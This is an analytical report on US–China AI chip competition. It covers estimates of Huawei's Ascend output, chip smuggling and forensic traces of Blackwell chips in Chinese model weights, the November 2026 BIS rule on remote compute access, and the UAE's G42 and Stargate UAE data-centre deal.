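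Researchers disagree about how many chips Huawei makes, but all find it far behind Nvidia. The table lists their assumptions. Epoch AI's and the council's percentages compare the published processing power of the chips each company makes in a year.

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Main assumption | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | Huawei uses stockpiled, smuggled and plainer memory as well as Chinese HBM | Under 4% in 2026 |
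| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | About 240,000 | CXMT expands on schedule | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2 million | Production is double the top public estimates | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 1 million | Production matches the top public estimates | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | Processors are plentiful and memory is the limit | Not given |

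McGuire, who made the council's estimates, presented the high case as very aggressive. But its figure for 2025, 800,000 chips, is almost exactly the number that Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues now think Huawei made that year, so his median case was probably too low. His conclusion still holds, because Huawei's share falls even in the high case. Nvidia is making more chips each year and improving them faster than Huawei is. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as powerful as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

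Epoch AI also tested assumptions that favour Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. With a very rapid expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 might equal 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia will make in 2028. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. Measured that way, its output using only Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

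Even a chip supply equal to a small share of Nvidia's output can be enough to train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. McGuire puts the largest data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus, at about 275,000 H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. Huawei's 2026 chips could in principle match the computing power of about three such data centres, but many Chinese developers share the chips and use a large portion to serve customers, so no single company is likely to have anywhere near that much. Beijing could change this by directing the chips to one or two developers, as Barath Harithas of CSIS has warned.

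### Why Huawei looks stronger inside China

Investment banks and market researchers give much more favourable forecasts. Morgan Stanley expects Huawei to take 62 per cent of China's domestic market for AI chips in 2026, and The Next Web, which cites the forecast, reports that Nvidia's share has fallen to roughly zero. TrendForce, which CSIS cites, expects all Chinese designers together to reach only 50 per cent. The two firms must be measuring different things, and Morgan Stanley may be leaving out imports.

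A company's market share can rise without it producing more. Suppose Huawei supplies 60 units of computing power, other Chinese makers 40 and Nvidia 100. Huawei then has 30 per cent of the market. If Nvidia leaves and the Chinese makers don't increase production, Huawei's share doubles to 60 per cent while the country's supply of new computing power falls by half. Something like this has happened in China since 2025, although Huawei's output has also grown.

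Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects Chinese companies to supply $91 billion worth of AI chips in 2028, slightly more than the $88 billion worth it expects Chinese customers to want, according to Aigazine. This forecast also needs careful reading, because it is in dollars and a dollar buys less arithmetic from Huawei than from Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which would give Nvidia's chip 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At those prices, $91 billion of Huawei chips could do about as much arithmetic as $27 billion of Nvidia's, though memory bandwidth per dollar would be about equal.

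Bernstein and Epoch AI could both be nearly right. At $20,000 each, $91 billion would buy about 4.6 million chips. If each were half as powerful as an H100, together they would equal about 2.3 million H100s. That is more than the one million or so that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make from Chinese memory in 2028, though this estimate leaves out other Chinese designers. It is only 2 or 3 per cent of the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year. China could meet all the demand that Bernstein forecasts and remain a small producer by world standards, because the forecast covers only what Chinese customers are likely to spend, which is far less than American companies spend.

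Goldman Sachs expects a slower transition. Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) reports that the bank expects China's supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46 per cent a year until 2035, and Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that the bank expects demand to grow by 17 per cent a year. At those rates, the ratio of supply to demand would rise about ninefold over ten years. Goldman says this would narrow the gap between supply and demand. If supply still falls short in 2035, China must have been making less than a ninth of the advanced wafers it needed in 2025. The forecast covers phone and computer chips too, so it does not directly contradict Bernstein's.

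### The approved American chips in Huawei terms

The 879,868 American chips that Washington approved for China by May 2026 give a sense of scale. They were Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. AMD's chip is about a third faster on paper, but the volume cap allowed so few of them that treating every chip as an H200 changes the result by only about 1 per cent. An H200 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and an Ascend 910C about 752 trillion. So:

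879,868 × 989/752 ≈ 1.16 million Ascend 910Cs

Huawei lists the Ascend 950's speed for 8-bit numbers as 1,000 trillion operations a second. The H200's is 1,979 trillion, so the approved chips have the combined speed of about 1.74 million Ascend 950s. The next table compares that number with Huawei's output in 2026.

| Estimate of Huawei's output | In H200 equivalents | Months of output approved |
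|---|---|---|
| Low: 250,000 910Cs (Patel and colleagues) | 190,000 | 56 |
| Middle: 1.5 million chips of several types (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | 12 |
| High: 2 million chips, half 910Cs and half 950s (Council on Foreign Relations) | 1.27 million | 8 |

The low estimate has proved wrong for 2026 because it left out the remaining foreign memory and the 950PR. It is a better guide to what Huawei could make with HBM once its foreign stock is gone. The middle estimate is the most credible for 2026, and by that estimate the amount Washington approved equals about a year of Huawei's production.

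These figures probably understate the value of the American chips. If a 910C delivers 60 per cent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek found, the 879,868 approved H200s equal nearly 1.5 million 910Cs. The H200s also contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China cannot buy separately. At 141 gigabytes each, they hold more than five times as much HBM as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can equip with Chinese-made HBM in 2026.

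Nvidia may have sold about 89,000 H200s to China in the quarter to October, equal to only about five weeks of Huawei's output on the middle estimate.

### Whether refusal speeds up the substitute

Huawei executives say that American pressure helped the company, according to Tech Policy Press. They have reasons to say this whether or not it is true, since it makes Huawei look good, appeals to the Chinese government that supports it, and might persuade Washington to relax its controls. But the claim is at least plausible, and CSIS describes how it could work. For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and machines, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones. After 2022 they had to worry that Washington would cut them off, which gave them a reason to want a domestic supplier as insurance.

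CSIS's best evidence is about chipmaking machines. Before the controls, Chinese manufacturers had about 10 to 15 per cent of their home market for these machines. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 per cent. Some companies had begun looking for alternatives to American suppliers before the controls. CSIS reports in an earlier study that the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to this work after Washington put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019. But most of the new Chinese machines probably make older types of chip, so these gains have helped AI chip production less than the percentages suggest.

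Chinese industrial policy is much older than the controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports them, argues that Xi Jinping's demand for self-reliance was never a response to American policy. The government began its largest programme for the chip industry in 2014 and has since put an estimated $150 billion into it. Its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. ITIF (2025), a think tank critical of the controls, points out that Huawei already had an AI chip in 2019, the original Ascend 910, made by TSMC. The programme aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by 2025, but despite this funding they supplied about 30 per cent. The controls seem to have given an already well-funded effort willing customers.

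Refusing to sell China chips sends customers to Huawei, but the separate refusal to sell China the machines that make chips limits what Huawei can offer them. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received an EUV machine in 2019, it would have bought many more and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Nobody can verify this, but the half-density processors and the scarce HBM broadly support it. A government could therefore sell China chips and withhold the machines without contradiction, hoping to weaken both Huawei's sales and its production. This was roughly American policy in early 2026.

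Extra customers do little for Huawei in the short run, because it already cannot make enough chips to meet demand and more orders do not increase its supply of HBM. Blablová and Rahman estimate that Nvidia legally delivered about a million of its weakened chips to China in 2024, yet Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends that year and 805,000 the next. In the earlier formula, refusal produces little replacement compute in 2026. It could produce much more by the end of the decade, once orders placed now have paid for new factories and demanding developers have used CANN for several years. The effect on software may be the most important, since CANN improves mainly through use, and developers who can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to use it.

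Econometric studies cover only parts of this chain. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with unaffected suppliers. The affected companies' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they made up for this with new partners at home or in friendly countries. These findings support one step in the argument about substitutes, because Chinese companies well beyond the official list lost American suppliers, but the paper does not measure how well those companies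 replaced them.

An early version of Han, Jiang and Mei's *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* found that when U.S. and Chinese patents in a field drew less on each other, Chinese companies filed more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This is consistent with companies working hard to reinvent what they used to buy. But it is a correlation, and companies may file patents because the government rewards them for it.

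Studies of other refusals find stronger effects. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared French regions during the Napoleonic Wars, when the blockade kept out British yarn more effectively in some places than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their lead after the wars. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that after China restricted its exports of rare earths, industries elsewhere that relied on the metals patented and exported more. But in both cases the refused buyers could get the equipment they needed to adapt. Huawei cannot buy EUV machines, so these studies probably overstate how quickly it can respond.

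Washington may no longer have much control over the pressure on China to develop its own chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips creates this pressure, which implies that selling them would relieve it. But Beijing has since limited imports itself, so Huawei has kept its protected market even while American licences were available. Fear of another cut-off helps to explain those limits, and Washington will not remove that fear by approving some sales. Selling chips would slow Huawei much more if Beijing let Chinese companies buy them freely, and their orders for the H200 suggest that they would probably buy them.

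## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers who cannot buy the American chips they want can buy smuggled ones or rent computing power in another country instead of using Huawei's chips. American rules generally allowed such renting until November 2026. These routes matter most for training. Epoch AI (2026) judged from 1,604 job advertisements by Chinese companies that they still rarely train models on domestic chips.

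### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chips smuggled into China had the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more than half of China's AI compute.

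Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips reaching users in China. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled up the result to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each seems to sell. The first method gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods rely on some of the same press reports.

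The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Each known chip could therefore represent anywhere from 1.25 to 10 smuggled chips.

Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. The estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the grey market from CNAS. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, attributes to Epoch AI a much higher estimate of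 about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly twice the top of the range in Epoch AI's April report, so it either comes from later work or is a mistake.

Customs records provide evidence independent of prosecutors and journalists. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit trade, examined six months of government records and thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low.

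In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and arrested an executive, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed it on to China. Prosecutors explicitly claimed in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion of hardware did. Epoch AI cautions that most of the allegations in its database, including these, remain unproven in court. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

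Epoch AI's central estimate works out at 466,000 actual chips over two years. That is far more than the tens of thousands Amodei thought smugglers could obtain, but less than the million he doubted they could reach. At about $31,000 each, the average in the Supermicro case, the chips would have cost around $15 billion.

When the United States refuses to license chip sales, Chinese buyers who turn to smugglers pay more. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a developer with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20, and that demand in the grey market seemed to fall when Washington lifted the block. Some licensed chips therefore replace smuggled ones, so licensed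 sales increase China's total computing power by less than the computing power of the chips sold.

### Traces of banned chips in published models

Estimates of smuggling do not show who used the chips. Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looked for evidence of this in the weights that Chinese developers publish. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) summarises the group's report of 12 November 2026. DePue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models released since April, two each from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. The chips need a licence from Washington, which is not known to have granted one to any of these companies.

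Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the method relies on the random-looking numbers a program fills the model with before training. A fixed algorithm generates them from a starting value, called a seed, so repeating the calculation in the same way gives the same numbers. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each number ends up. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, have 132 cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost intact. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce those few.

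He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*. The most direct test used real chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them.

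This is strong evidence that somebody used a Blackwell chip to create the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It is weaker evidence about the training, because a developer can create the starting weights on one machine and train the model on another. The report says the finding "supports, without proving" that Blackwell chips did the training. The weights also can't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. If it rented them abroad, it may not have broken any American rule. Specially configured AMD chips might leave the same pattern, although DePue ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks them very unlikely for the others. The US restricts those chips too, so their use would hardly change the implications for export controls.

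An analysis by New Runtime, which Soha cites, comes closest to a rebuttal. It notes that the public code leaves out two of the six models and that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he has not named them. The Vanguard found no comment from the Chinese companies.

Not every Chinese developer seems to have had Blackwell chips, since the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still carry traces of Hopper. It is hard to tell from those traces whether chips were smuggled, because the H800, which Nvidia once sold to China legally, leaves the same pattern as the banned H100, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

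DePue estimates that five training runs behind the Blackwell models needed about 12,000 of the chips in total (range 7,000 to 22,000), though he has little confidence in these numbers. By processing power, 12,000 B200s equal about 27,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of the central smuggling estimate. This figure omits the compute developers need for experiments and for serving users, but it still supports Barath Harithas's argument that a country's total stock of chips matters less than what its best developers can assemble.

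Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand, Tom's Hardware reports. A senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder. Neither official published evidence. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of the hidden data centres described in the report, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

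### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies could get plenty of Blackwell computing power without smuggling chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, worth more than $2.5 billion, were for use by ByteDance, which owns TikTok. That is three times as many as DePue thinks all five training runs needed. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, though Malaysia had other customers too.

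Fortune (2025) cites a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their data in March 2025 to build models in a data centre there and take the models home. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese companies renting computing power through subsidiaries in the region. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that it made no sense to keep chips out of mainland China but let Chinese companies do as they liked with them in Malaysia.

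The line between renting and owning is not always clear. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The hardware included at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000, and American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

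Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved most of this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS answered them a year later with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which confirmed that the licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned buyers everywhere outside the United States. The guidance does not say how many chips such buyers had acquired in the meantime. It allowed genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules to keep using and servicing the chips they had, and it placed no new limits on renting computing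 power.

### The interim rule of November 2026

BIS tried to close that gap on 16 November 2026. Its interim rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS adds up the scores of all the chips involved. An H200 scores about 15,800, so:

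12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to 750. The limit for the more powerful Blackwell B200 is about 330 chips. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order more than twice as much without a licence.

The limit allows experiments and small models, but hardly a leading model. DePue's estimate implies an average of 2,400 Blackwell chips per training run. A run that takes 2,400 chips two to three months would take 330 chips well over a year.

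The rule covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a company elsewhere also counts as giving a Chinese firm access if it trains models for that firm or provides models to it. Separate data centres count as one if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster among several buildings.

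BIS relies on suppliers to check this. If a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. An existing operator that provides Chinese companies with more compute than the limit allows has 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. The National Law Review (2026) gives 19 November as the expected effective date, which would make the deadline 17 February 2027.

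A second requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports each month. The limit on Chinese customers has no such exemption for American operators.

Under the rule, BIS will review applications for large rentals case by case, whereas it still presumes denial for most direct sales of advanced chips to China. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media. Katten notes that this exemption seems to conflict with the rule's introduction, according to which operators of these systems will need a licence after 90 days.

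The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Because the new rule focuses more on who uses the chips, Washington now has tighter control over rented compute than under Biden's plan. However, it has dropped the planned licence requirement for exporting unpublished model weights.

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. Its powers cover goods, software and technology but not services, as it acknowledged in earlier advice on rented compute. The new rule treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips, which BIS does regulate. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly allows this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* notes, but it has not become law. A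 data-centre owner could use that history against BIS in court, though any owner who wants more American chips has a reason to avoid a court case.

It is also hard to predict how strictly BIS will apply the rule, because BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes open tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a dispute with China.

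### Reactions in China and the host countries

Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Tencent has a motive to complain if it wants the rule relaxed, but as a listed company it also has a motive to reassure investors, so his admission carries some weight. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, said it violated an understanding between the two countries, and promised to take necessary measures. Yet eight days later Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States, so the rule did not immediately end the truce.

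Malaysia was already cooperating to some extent. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the government planned tighter rules, as Fortune (2025) reported. In June the government said it was verifying the reports about the visiting engineers. Shortly before the November rule, the trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but its large data-centre industry also needs American chips. The rule adds to the pressure, because the Commerce Department says it may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations when countries tolerate evasion.

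### Leverage over renters and owners

Renting gives Washington a kind of leverage that licensing H200s did not. Beijing could hold those chips at its border to stop its companies from depending on them, but it has much less control over what those companies rent in Malaysia or Thailand. So Chinese developers kept relying on American chips abroad while their government tried to reduce that reliance at home. Lau's reaction suggests that losing access would hurt, as the argument for keeping buyers dependent predicts.

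But cutting off a customer's access works only if the customer still needs it. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the weights to China and run them on Huawei's chips. DePue estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each took two to three months to train, so a company already renting enough chips in November could train another model of that size within the 90-day transition period.

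A cut-off does more damage to a renter's next AI model than to one it has already trained. In the bargaining model, the finished weights improve the renter's outside option, but by less as competitors release better ones. Washington's leverage over the renter is therefore weak just after a training run and grows again as the weights age. A company that depends on rented chips to answer users' requests is more exposed, because its service suffers as soon as the operator cuts it off, unless it can move to other chips.

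The owner of a smuggled chip can train one model after another on it, and the US government may not know the chip exists. The owner will eventually need new chips, but old ones stay useful for a long time, as China's continued use of Hopper chips in 2026 shows.

This difference makes restricting rentals risky. Gomes argues that refusing access without a supervised alternative pushes demand into channels that are harder to see. The grey market's apparent response to the H20 ban supports him, and some customers who lose rented compute will probably look for smuggled chips. They are unlikely to replace all of it, since smuggled chips cost more and a large cluster is hard to assemble in secret. Licensing monitored rentals would keep more of the demand visible, but it would also let Chinese companies take home the models they train.

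## The United Arab Emirates and the Abu Dhabi data centres

In May 2025 the United States agreed to a plan close to monitored rentals on a very large scale. The UAE would build a group of data centres near Abu Dhabi, American companies would use most of the chips, and other users would have to pass checks. But the UAE is an authoritarian state, and its national security adviser controls the company building the site. Washington therefore has to consider what the UAE itself might do with the chips, as well as whether China could gain access to them.

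### G42 and its break with China

G42 is the UAE's main AI developer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of the president.

G42 once had close ties with China. It owned shares in ByteDance and other Chinese companies and bought equipment from Huawei. It also drew scrutiny for alleged links to China's military and intelligence services, according to Lawfare. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It sold its Chinese shares early the next year.

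In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board (Microsoft 2024). G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding security agreement, which they drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The US government was not formally a party to the deal, according to Just Security, though senior officials publicly endorsed it.

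G42 turned away from China before it had any large supply of American chips. This suggests that the prospect of being refused chips can win concessions from a buyer that has no good substitute. But the concession was incomplete. The ByteDance shares that G42 sold went to another investment vehicle that, Lawfare reports, Sheikh Tahnoon also controls. In 2025, TAMM, a platform for Emirati government services, still ran on Tencent's cloud. The equipment in G42's data centres matters more for the security of American chips than who holds ByteDance shares, but the public evidence that G42 removed its Huawei equipment comes mostly from G42 itself.

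### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the larger project in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the published terms. G42 will build a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres and operate it with several American companies. Only the largest American cloud companies and approved cloud providers may use the compute. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of chips and to work with Washington on customer checks. G42 is also to lead a group of companies that will invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

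According to press reports, the UAE would be able to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there. Just Security calculates that the finished campus could hold 2.5 million Nvidia B200s. It also cites an unnamed American official who said that by 2029 the most powerful AI training facility might be in the UAE instead of the United States.

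David Sacks defended the deal partly by citing matching Emirati investment in the United States. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a promise to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. This is less of a concession than it sounds, because data centre investors normally share in the profits. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) adds that the sums announced in such deals often include projects already under way.

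When the two governments announced the deal, it still lacked the terms that would determine who controls the compute. According to Just Security, the missing terms included what say Washington would have over how the chips are used, what security information it would receive, who could log in remotely, and what penalties it could impose. Just Security also asked what role G42 would have in managing chips it did not own.

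Electricity gives American companies a strong reason to build in the UAE. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years for a connection. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. But the full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now, so the UAE must first build most of the supply.

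### Stargate UAE and what it could train

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says OpenAI will use the chips but G42 will probably own them. The first 200 megawatts should hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips, judging by The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* and Epoch AI's estimate that the chips will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s.

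As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that these 200 megawatts were running. Khazna, the G42-backed company building them, said in September that it would deliver them in the fourth quarter, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported in October that they were almost finished. The National wrote later that month that it was unclear how far the work had got. On 18 November, Epoch AI listed the site's computing power as zero and expected the first two buildings to open in December, but its latest satellite picture was a year old. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the full gigawatt in January 2028.

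To see what the first phase could do, suppose it holds 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and all of them work on one model. Let the training run take 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 per cent of that speed. Then:

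time = 5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

At 30 per cent, the run would take 77 days. Using 8-bit numbers would double the chips' speed and cut the 58 days to 29, though the lower precision makes training harder to keep stable. The full gigawatt, with about eight times the computing power, could in principle finish the run in a week.

The first phase would have about 40 times as many chips as Will DePue's average estimate for the Chinese models he traced to Blackwell hardware. But that estimate covers only the final training run. A developer also needs chips for experiments and, above all, people who know what to run. G42 has trained models, including the Arabic model Jais, but none at the frontier.

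G42 could get a cluster like this without seizing OpenAI's chips. Its reported yearly share is a fifth of 500,000 chips, or 100,000, which is as many as in the whole first phase. Two years of purchases would be equivalent to about 506,000 H100s. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that more than about 400,000 in two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres.

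### What each side conceded, and when

The table lists the main concessions in order.

| Date | The UAE and G42 | The United States and its companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to early 2024 | G42 begins to replace Chinese hardware and sells its Chinese shares | None announced |
| April 2024 | G42 moves to Microsoft's cloud and accepts binding security terms | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion, with Washington's blessing |
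| May 2025 | The UAE promises customer checks, investment in American data centres and an end to AI ties with China | Washington agrees in outline to large yearly chip sales |
| November 2025 | None announced | Washington authorises G42's own first large purchase |
| July 2026 | None announced, but the UAE has helped the United States in its war with Iran | BIS lets named recipients, including G42, buy chips without a licence |

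Washington kept the UAE waiting for months after the May 2025 announcement. In June American officials had not yet decided on the security conditions or how to enforce them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. In October construction was well under way but the export rules were still undefined, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape*. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the UAE to finalise its American investments before it got the chips.

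The delay hurt the UAE more than the United States. G42 was building data centres that would be worth little without American chips, while Nvidia had other customers for everything it could make. The United States therefore had most of the bargaining leverage in 2025, and Washington used it to ask for concessions before the chips shipped.

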